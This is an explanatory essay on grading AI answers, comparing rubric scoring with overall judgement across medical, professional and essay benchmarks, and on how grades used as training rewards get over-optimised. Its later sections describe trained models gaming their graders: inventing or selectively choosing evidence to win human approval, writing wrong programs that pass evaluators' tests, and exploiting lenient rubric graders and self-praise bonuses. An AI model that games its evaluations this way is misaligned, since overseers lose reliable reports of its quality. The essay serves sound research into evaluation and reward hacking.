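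### Adding up criteria

HealthBench uses rubrics. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped OpenAI build it, and each of its 5,000 conversations has its own physician-written rubric. The criteria describe what a good reply to that particular conversation should do and which mistakes it should avoid. Good features carry positive points and mistakes carry negative points. If criterion *j* is worth *p*ⱼ points, and *m*ⱼ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

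$$s = \frac{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

The numerator is the sum of the points for every criterion met, including penalties. The denominator is the most points a reply could earn. A reply that earns 12 of 20 positive points and incurs a 4-point penalty scores 8/20, or 0.40. Large penalties can push the result below zero, so OpenAI clips the benchmark score to the range from 0 to 1.

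Physicians write HealthBench's criteria, but a model usually applies them. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, lets users choose the grading model and defaults to GPT-4o mini. Anyone comparing two HealthBench scores needs to know which model did the grading for each.

Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) describe a later version, HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations between clinicians and AI systems. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians adjudicated each example, so it depends less on one physician's opinion. Specialists also wrote their own replies, with web access and no time limit, and the best AI system outscored them.

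LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* lists a length-adjusted score as the main measure. Without adjustment, long replies have an advantage, because every extra sentence might meet another criterion. A doctor's three-line reply could earn few points even if it was exactly what a colleague needed.

### Choosing the better piece of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, used overall judgement. The benchmark has 1,320 work tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional. They ranked the work and wrote a detailed justification. The main result for each model is how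 often graders judged its work better than or equal to the professional's.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, so each model required 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value *H* of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

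$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a tie and a clear preference count as half an agreement. Experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7 percent of the time.

The five-point gap is more significant than it looks because random verdicts would agree 50 percent of the time if nobody chose a tie, or 56 percent if graders chose all three verdicts equally often. The automated grader achieved only two thirds to three quarters of the experts' agreement above those baselines. It did worst on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because of self-preference.

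The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

GDPval also makes some use of rubrics. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that the graders used detailed rubrics to decide which work was better, though their verdict was still a preference. Patwardhan and colleagues published a conference version in 2026, and the 220 public tasks now come with expert-written rubrics.

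Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, used those rubrics to test Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with and without a tool for viewing images, including pages of its own documents. It scored 88.1 percent with the tool and 88.2 percent without it. They say the tool made little difference because the important information in the tasks is in spreadsheets and machine-readable text. But the original human graders also cared about appearance, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout. Carbon may produce tidy files without viewing them, or its files may look worse without the tool in ways the rubrics don't cover. Experts could find out by comparing the files it made with and without the tool.

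### When the rubric picks the wrong answer

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI what to do about a sore knee. A physician has written this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol instead of ibuprofen | +7 | Met | Met |
| Explains that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding | +6 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +4 | Met | Not met |
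| Suggests rest, ice or gentle exercise | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the reader to stop taking warfarin | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 20/20 = 1.00 | 13/20 = 0.65 |

Answer A also includes advice to take one gram of paracetamol every two hours. That adds up to 12 grams a day, three times the usual maximum for an adult and enough to cause liver failure. Answer B gives a safe dose. A competent physician would prefer B despite its omissions, but A has a perfect score because the rubric's author did not think to include a criterion about overdoses.

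Adding the missing criterion helps only if the penalty is large enough. With a 5-point penalty, A scores 15/20, or 0.75, and still beats B. The penalty has to exceed 7 points to put B ahead. A longer rubric requires a larger penalty. If there were 40 positive points and A earned all of them while B earned 26, the penalty for the overdose would have to exceed 14 points.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that grading by rubric generally checks only the stated criteria and does not look for false or unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer. This weakness applies to their own benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, whose 615 questions come from business-school cases, with rubrics based on the instructors' solutions. Rubric writers can add penalties for common mistakes, but AI systems also make mistakes that nobody expected.

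A physician using overall judgement might catch the overdose, but could also skim past the dose in a long, well-organised answer. The scientists who evaluated answers about their own papers mostly overlooked invented references until a checklist prompted them to check. Rubrics help graders catch the faults that were expected, and overall judgement leaves them room to notice others.

### Where the disagreement goes

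The strongest evidence that rubrics can make graders agree comes from MKA, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks collected by Singh and colleagues. Each task requires information from visual material such as blueprints, X-rays or maps. The rubrics average 71 criteria, weighted from 1 to 5, and the score is the weighted share of criteria the work meets.

For MKA, three experts separately graded one piece of AI work for each of 50 tasks, and any two of them agreed on 99.8 percent of verdicts. HealthBench's physicians agreed on less than 80 percent of theirs. The difference probably comes largely from the criteria. MKA's criteria state the expected value, the permitted margin of error or the required field, so the expert only has to check the work against them. Many of HealthBench's criteria require the physician to judge something less definite, such as whether a reply asked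 for enough information.

The agreement study used only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, so agreement on minor formatting points may be lower. But the researchers also removed redundant criteria that high-scoring work had passed, and keeping them would have made agreement easier.

A model grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, gave the same verdict as the experts 96.2 percent of the time without seeing the blueprints or X-rays. The rubrics alone contained nearly everything it needed. As in *PRBench*, most of the expert judgement had gone into deciding what to check. In MKA, the task's author made those decisions and a second expert reviewed them. Near-perfect agreement on whether the work meets 71 criteria is little evidence that they were the right criteria.

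Patel and colleagues had three people with business-school grading experience make those decisions separately. All three read the same questions and the same instructors' solutions. Each wrote a rubric before seeing the AI's answer, then used it to grade that answer. On the ten answers that all three graded, only 46.7 percent of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and the scores for one answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

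The ten answers gave only 30 pairs of scores, 14 of which were close, so the true rate of close pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 65 percent. The graders may have disagreed about whether the answers met their criteria as well as about what the criteria should be. Having them swap rubrics and grade again would separate these causes.

Still, when the graders later saw a model-generated rubric for each question, they rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 96 percent of comparisons, they considered the model's rubric either closely aligned with their own or different but valid. Valid rubrics can therefore give the same answer quite different scores.

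A shared rubric hides this kind of disagreement because every expert grades by the same author's choices, so a reader who sees only the final agreement rate could easily think the experts agree about quality. A shared rubric does let experts argue about the criteria before they see any answers, when nobody knows which model a change would favour.

### Turning criteria into one number

Even experts who agree on every criterion may combine them differently. BusinessCaseBench reports two totals, the average share of criteria met and the share of questions on which an answer met all of them:

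| Model | Average share of criteria met | Questions with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 32.4% |

Changing how the total is calculated swaps the order of the top two models and of the bottom two, though both differences are within the margin of error. It has a larger effect on how good the models seem. Half the answers lack something the instructor expected, even though an 88 percent average suggests they are nearly complete.

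Singh and colleagues decided against requiring every criterion because one grading mistake could fail an excellent piece of work. Their error rates show how serious this would be. The model grader wrongly failed 2.1 percent of the criteria that experts passed. If those mistakes are independent, the probability that a perfect piece of work gets through all 71 criteria is

$$(1 - 0.021)^{71} \approx 0.22$$

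so nearly four out of five perfect pieces of work would fail.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied how experts themselves combine criteria into an overall rating. They used 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each reviewer scored a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Kitch and Shah estimated the typical overall rating for each combination of criterion scores, assuming only that a higher criterion score never lowers that rating.

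Contribution mattered most, accounting for 47 percent of the criteria's ability to predict the overall rating. But no fixed set of weights described the reviewers' ratings well. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the paper's other scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. A weighted sum would add the same amount in both cases. To these reviewers, a clear presentation was worth much less if the paper was unsound, just as good advice about ice is worth little in an answer that recommends an overdose.

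Individual reviewers also departed from the typical overall rating for a given set of criterion scores. Kitch and Shah estimated the effect on decisions with a simplified model in which the conference accepts the 29 percent of papers with the highest average ratings. When they replaced each reviewer's overall rating with the typical one for the same criterion scores, about 16 percent of accept or reject decisions changed.

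Some of these changes may reflect rounding more than reviewers' priorities. Reviewers must choose an even number, but the rating implied by their criterion scores can be any value from 0 to 10. Someone whose scores imply a 5 has to give a 4 or a 6. If the implied ratings were spread evenly across the scale, rounding alone would produce an average difference of half a point, compared with the 0.9 that Kitch and Shah found. Many papers were also close to the cut-off, and moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by a single step would change the decision on about 30 percent of submissions.

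Kitch and Shah point out that reviewers can have good reasons to depart from the usual pattern, such as a consideration that no criterion covers. For example, a reviewer might reasonably give a sound, well-written paper a low overall rating after finding that its main result had already appeared elsewhere. Replacing that rating with the typical one would remove useful information along with the reviewer's quirks.

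### Evidence from essay marking

The closest comparisons of rubric scoring and overall judgement come from education, where the work being graded is student essays. Essays test how well students write, so the results may not carry over to medical advice or legal analysis.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared models' scores with human scores on three collections of student essays. (Analytic scoring means scoring traits such as grammar and organisation separately.) The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed most closely with people when it gave a single overall score:

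| Task | Weighted kappa, short instructions | Weighted kappa, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Three separate traits | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Six separate traits | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Detailed descriptions of each score improved agreement on the overall score for all five models, but usually reduced it on separate traits. This seems to favour overall judgement, but the three collections differ in their students and marking scales, and the graders were fairly old models rather than experts. Agreement is also often higher on a total than on its parts, because errors on different parts partly cancel out.

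*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows that a total score can mask disagreement on individual criteria. Three students of Korean language and literature graded 30 essays, 24 of them by AI, on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The reliability of one reader's total score was 0.605, but the readers hardly agreed on some of the most interesting qualities, with reliability between 0.09 and 0.19 for the two creativity criteria and natural Korean phrasing.

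The AI essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. Spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 8.19 of those points, or 44.7 percent. Every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The student essays had the highest average, or tied for it, in both kinds of creativity and in natural phrasing.

The rubric's weights affected the size of this gap, because half the points were for expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework that the readers consulted. But the AI essays would still have been about ten points ahead without the points for spelling and style, and they also led under the other weightings that Park and Han tried. The study is better evidence about the rubric than about whether AI writes better than students, because it had only six student essays and the readers were guessing which essays were by AI as they graded.

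*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence in favour of rubrics. It used 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, graded by two to five people on a total of 103 criteria. Replacing one person with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement on 91 criteria, and models passed the alternative annotator test on 90. The researchers tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, so some of the success may come from choosing the best combination afterwards. The result still suggests that models can apply many specific criteria about as consistently as people can.

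None of these studies had the same experts grade the same answers both by rubric and by overall judgement. A trial that did could use answers with known errors, some covered by the rubric and some not, to show which method catches more.

### Choosing a method, or using both

Rubrics suit questions for which experts can say in advance what a good answer contains, especially when there are many answers to grade. Singh and colleagues' experts spent three to eight hours per task collecting the files, solving the task and writing the rubric. GDPval's method takes more than nine hours of comparisons per task for every model. If a model can apply the rubric, writing one saves expert time from about the first model tested. *PaperBench*'s rubrics took tens of hours each, so more models would have to be tested before they saved time. Rubrics also show developers which parts of an answer failed.

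Overall judgement is better when very different answers could be good, or when the parts of an answer have to work together. ProofCouncil's flawless solution to First Proof's Problem 5 took a different approach from First Proof's own proof. A rubric based on that proof might have given it few points. Overall judgement also makes sense for a small number of important answers, since nobody has to spend hours writing criteria they will use only once.

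For advice that could hurt someone, a rubric with a veto is safer than either method alone. The grader scores the criteria as usual, but a fatal error sets the total to zero:

$$\text{final score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer contains a fatal error} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the knee example, A's score falls from 1.00 to 0 and B's stays at 0.65. The rubric for Alexander's data science projects had a similar rule for made-up data.

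A veto limited to a list of known errors would still miss the overdose if nobody had listed it, so the grader should also answer an open question, such as whether following the advice could seriously harm the reader. This brings back some of the disagreement that the rubric was meant to remove, because experts will differ about what counts as serious. If the grader has to quote the dangerous sentence and explain the harm, a second expert can check that explanation.

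There should be few veto criteria. At the error rate of MKA's model grader, five of them would wrongly give zero to about 10 percent of perfect answers. The same grader passed 7.1 percent of the criteria that experts failed, so it would also miss some fatal errors. If fatal errors are rare, a person can check each veto without much work, but an expert would have to read a sample of the answers that passed to find the missed errors.

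Experts can also give an overall preference and then fill in the rubric, in that order because they may be reluctant to contradict a score they have just added up. When the two conflict, they explain why. Suppose the rubric favors answer A but a physician prefers answer B. If the physician's reason is that A recommends an overdose, the rubric needs another criterion or a veto. If the reason is that B is shorter, somebody has to decide whether length should count.

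## What happens when grades become a reward signal?

To train on grades, developers usually either fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers or have a model grade each answer against a rubric and use the score as the reward. If nobody decides whether length should count, training on the grades can turn a mild preference for long answers into a habit of never giving short ones.

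### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a grader preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, while an answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. Fitting adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the graders' choices as well as possible. If three quarters of physicians prefer answer A, its best-fitting lead is ln 3, or about 1.1 points. Reinforcement learning on these scores usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

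The scores depend on who made the comparisons. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two AI answers, mostly from public sites where users had already voted. Three physicians then compared each pair of answers. They were unanimous on 55.2 percent of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed on average about 70 percent of the time. They matched the users' votes 60 to 64 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to the votes would therefore learn somewhat different preferences from one fitted to the physicians' choices, though much of the mismatch comes from the physicians' disagreements with one another.

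### Using a rubric as the reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the second approach. One of its questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining the partial correction and 8 for other details. The reward is the share of the points earned, the same weighted average as in *PaperBench*.

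An answer that recommended all 780 at once would lose 9 of the 22 points, but a lenient grader could still give it the other 13, for a reward of 0.59. The rubric's only penalty is one point, for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

Models wrote these rubrics from reference answers, for about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to every question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the 16 answers with one another by computing

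$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Answers with a positive *A* become more likely. Equal generosity to all 16 therefore cancels out, but generosity to the long ones does not.

Gunjal and colleagues tried several rewards and tested the resulting models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of training:

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
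|---|---|
| One overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Score guided by a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Score guided by a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Score guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubrics clearly helped, and those written by models were about as useful as those written by people when the models had a reference answer to work from. In the last three rows, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one score, which worked slightly better in the main experiments than adding up scores for each criterion.

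However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the test. Physicians had written the test's criteria, but a model that had learned what this grader rewards would still have scored well on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where the choice of grader hardly matters, the best rubric method beat scoring without a rubric by a relative 7 percent, compared with up to 31 percent on HealthBench.

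Physicians had more say in Lyu and colleagues' rubrics. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria that fitted the physicians' majority choice, one physician revised them, and another had to approve the result. Training on these rubrics raised a small model's score on HealthBench-Hard from 5.2 to 22.9 percent. The physicians' work cost $15,173 and took 632 hours, or about five and a half minutes per question. That time covered three comparisons and at least two reviews of a rubric with up to 20 criteria, so the reviews can't have been very thorough.

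*ConRub-Med* (2026) reports an even larger gain for another small model, 32.68 points on HealthBench-Hard. Two experts judged 99.3 percent of its criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86 percent of those generated by a single model. Even if every criterion is relevant, the list can still omit an important one.

The most convincing tests use graders who had no part in the training. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans against rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70 percent of research goals. This is good evidence that the training improved something experts value, although nobody carried out the plans.

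In mathematics, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used a model's verdicts on proofs to train part of a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Two sets of model graders had each estimated about 32, overrating the same two proofs. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the model graders share a blind spot, but a two-point gap is weak evidence of one, and the estimates were close overall.

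### Random errors and consistent ones

A reward can survive a lot of random error. Suppose that a share *p* of careful graders would prefer answer A to answer B, but each recorded choice has a probability *e* of being flipped by accident. The share recorded for A is then

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With *p* at 0.7 and *e* at 0.2, that is 0.62. Rearranging the formula shows why A stays ahead:

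$$\bigl[(1-2e)\,p + e\bigr] - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *e* is below one half, the right-hand side has the same sign as *p* − ½, so the better answer still wins given enough data. But its lead shrinks, in the example from 20 points to 12, and detecting the smaller lead takes nearly three times as many comparisons.

Consistent errors, like those that crowd raters share, do not average out. Suppose graders choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the extra length a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. An answer that 70 percent of graders would prefer at equal length scores about 0.85 points higher than its rival. If the reward model adds the same bonus each time the length increases by the same amount, the worse answer can outscore the better one after three increases, even if graders never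 saw an answer that long and would have hated it.

### Choosing the best of *n* answers

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that a model's answers to a medical question come in three kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 5 | 5 |
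| Careful | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Confident but wrong | 1% | 3 | 9 |

The grader is exactly right about 99 percent of answers. The program keeps a confident but wrong answer whenever there is at least one among the *n*, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it keeps a careful answer if there is one. The expected quality of the answer it keeps is

$$3\,(1 - 0.99^n) + 8\,(0.99^n - 0.79^n) + 5 \times 0.79^n$$

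| *n* | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| 64 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 8.9 | 3.4 |

When the highest-scoring answer is chosen from up to 16, it is mostly a careful one, and quality improves as the number of answers grows. With 64 answers, a confident but wrong one wins nearly half the time, and with 256, 92 percent of the time. The winning answer's score rises throughout. A developer who compared the grader with experts on 100 randomly chosen answers would expect to find one disagreement, and would probably approve the grader.

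Random mistakes do less damage. If the grader gave a 9 to a random 1 percent of answers, best-of-256 would usually keep one of those, with an average quality of about 5.8. The selection would be almost useless, but no worse than taking the first answer. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to sound confident, but it can't teach it to exploit random mistakes, because nothing in an answer predicts them.

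### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human graders would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models.

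They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is 0 when the selected answers have the same distribution as the original model's and grows as the two differ. For best-of-*n* it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or about 4.5 for *n* = 256. With *d* as the square root of this number, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

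where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results.

The labels in this experiment contained no random errors, since the large model always chose the answer it scored higher. The smaller reward models must therefore have acquired their faults in training. Gao and colleagues also show that, under simple assumptions such as a bell-shaped distribution, independent noise in the score makes true quality rise more slowly but never makes it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to unusual answers, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer track quality. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that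 longer is better and then apply that rule to extremely long ones.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, and that correcting for length did not prevent the decline in performance.

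### Learning to persuade

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the true standard was a model that training did not change. When people are the standard, training can also lead them to make more mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small, now dated models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

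After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, but the work was barely more correct. On questions about stories that the models got wrong both before and after training, false approvals rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. The trained models invented evidence or chose it selectively. Their programs became harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote, even when the programs were wrong.

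Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the set-up may explain much of this. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. The model in training received only the opening of each story, which in about 88 percent of cases was too little to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues provided full stories and also used a newer model and different prompts, accuracy rose above 70 percent and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

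They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, for which about a third of the task descriptions were incomplete. Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the stories to imitate people who have no time to check long texts. Many graders do seem to be in that position, but this seems a poor reason to leave the model unable to find the right answer. The study is better evidence about graders who cannot check an answer than about human feedback in general. A crowd rater judging whether zinc belongs in a yearly blood panel is in a similar position to a reward model that has never seen the story.

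### Gaming a rubric

Rubrics list exactly what earns points, which was supposed to make them harder to game. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model twice, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models checked the results, and a point counted as wrongly awarded only if all three rejected it.

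| Share of newly earned points that were wrong | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, early in training | 39% | 63% |
| Weak grader, late in training | 65% | 75% |
| Strong grader, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

The wrongly awarded points fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted part of what a criterion required, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. The first mistake could happen with the bicarbonate rubric, where one criterion requires the answer to show the calculation and then note the lower dose. A careless grader might award the points for the calculation alone.

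GPT-4o-mini was also the grader in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, so some of their HealthBench gain may have come from points that a stricter grader would not have awarded. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain.

Training with a better grader did not improve qualities the rubric left out. In medicine, when the three frontier models judged by the rubric, they chose the answers of the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8 percent of questions. When they judged without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points with training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

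The rubrics probably explain part of this, because 90.2 percent of their weight rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6 percent addressed errors or unwanted content. A model could score more points by adding claims than by checking them. However, no physician compared the answers, and the frontier models may share a bias against long ones. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, at 76.1 to 22.5 percent.

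Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of a consistent grading error by adding a known one. Their grader scored answers normally, then added a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Two of the eight combinations of bonus and task had no such effect, perhaps because the model produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

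The model began exploiting a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words after 116 training steps and one for self-praise after 478. Thorough answers are often long, so a bonus for length would presumably be among the first a model exploits.

### What reduces the gaming

Stopping training early works if somebody can tell when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on grades from GPT-4o-mini and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers every 20 steps. In medicine, the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72 percent, while the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then slipped. In science, the score from Claude fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent by step 600. Claude was not the grader in training because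 it cost 20 times as much to run.

The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Late in training, this raised Claude's score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. But the science score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, and the peaks were about as high without the method. A developer who can occasionally use a stronger grader would gain more by keeping the version of the model that scored highest.

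The criteria can also change during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers as the model develops and adds criteria for errors or strengths that the rubric missed. Models trained this way scored up to 8 points higher than those trained on fixed human-written rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find these gaps earlier, while a model is still writing the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) favours criteria that a program can verify and shows the grader only the evidence it needs for each criterion.

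Adding more penalties for errors may not help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalty criteria that a model had written, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suspect that the penalties missed the mistakes that the model being trained actually made. Experts could write better penalties after reading the highest-scoring answers from partway through training, because those answers would show any gap in the criteria that the model was exploiting.

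One low-effort safeguard is to apply the same limit to every answer. Goel and colleagues saw research plans grow much longer in early experiments, so they set a maximum length and penalised plans that exceeded it. This stops padding but not other ways of inflating the grade, and the right limit depends on the question.

### Training on grades that experts dispute

Even a grader that copied experts perfectly would reproduce their disagreements. Developers can handle these disagreements in several ways, and each teaches the model something different.

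Averaging is the simplest. Suppose that six in ten physicians prefer routine thiamine testing after bariatric surgery and four in ten prefer testing only patients with a risk factor. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. If training includes a penalty of strength *β* for leaving the original model, the ideal result is to give each answer *y* a probability of

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

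where *π*₀ is its probability under the original model. If the original model gave both answers equally often, *β* = 1 makes the trained model recommend routine testing 60 percent of the time, matching the physicians. With *β* = 0.1 the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, and it recommends routine testing 98 percent of the time. Strong optimisation therefore turns a narrow majority into a near-certain answer. Taking a majority vote first, as Lyu and colleagues did, discards even the size of the majority.

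Dropping disputed items avoids this. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training on the part of HealthBench where physicians strongly agreed on the criteria, such as sending emergencies to hospital and avoiding unsafe advice. These criteria give a clean reward, but the model learns nothing directly about the disputed questions and keeps its earlier behavior on them. Keeping only unanimous pairs would also have removed 45 percent of Lyu and colleagues' data. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, so dropping their disagreements would remove many of the cases that could teach a model to ask for that information.

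A third option is to fit a separate reward model for each group of graders. Suppose that 80 percent of clinicians prefer a terse answer to a longer one, but only 20 percent of patients do. A single reward model trained on equal numbers of each would score the two answers equally. Separate models would score the terse answer 1.4 points higher than the longer one for clinicians and 1.4 points lower for patients. The AI then learns to write for its reader, which is sensible for style but dangerous for facts, because it could also learn to repeat each group's misconceptions.

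The last option is to reward cautiously where experts split, for example by using the lowest grade instead of the average. Suppose that three physicians grade four answers to the thiamine question out of ten:

| Answer | Grades | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every year | 10, 9, 4 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Test only with a risk factor | 4, 5, 10 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Explain both policies and ask about risk factors | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
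| "Ask the surgical team" | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Averaging the grades favours yearly testing, which one physician considers poor advice. Using the lowest grade instead favours the answer that explains both policies, which is probably the better lesson when a mistake could hurt someone. But it ranks "Ask the surgical team" above both definite recommendations, so a model trained this way may learn to avoid saying anything that anyone could object to. It also lets the harshest physician set the reward, so developers should correct for differences in strictness before using it.

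## How can people grade answers that no one can fully check?

Even a cautious reward assumes that the experts behind it can recognise a bad answer, an assumption that becomes less safe as models overtake specialists. The organisers of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, keep its solutions private, so the specialists who audited it for Ansari and colleagues had to solve each problem themselves. Across 56 challenges, they found benchmark errors in 21 and only five errors by the model. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Anyone who graded a model against the original benchmark would have blamed the model for many of the question writers' mistakes.

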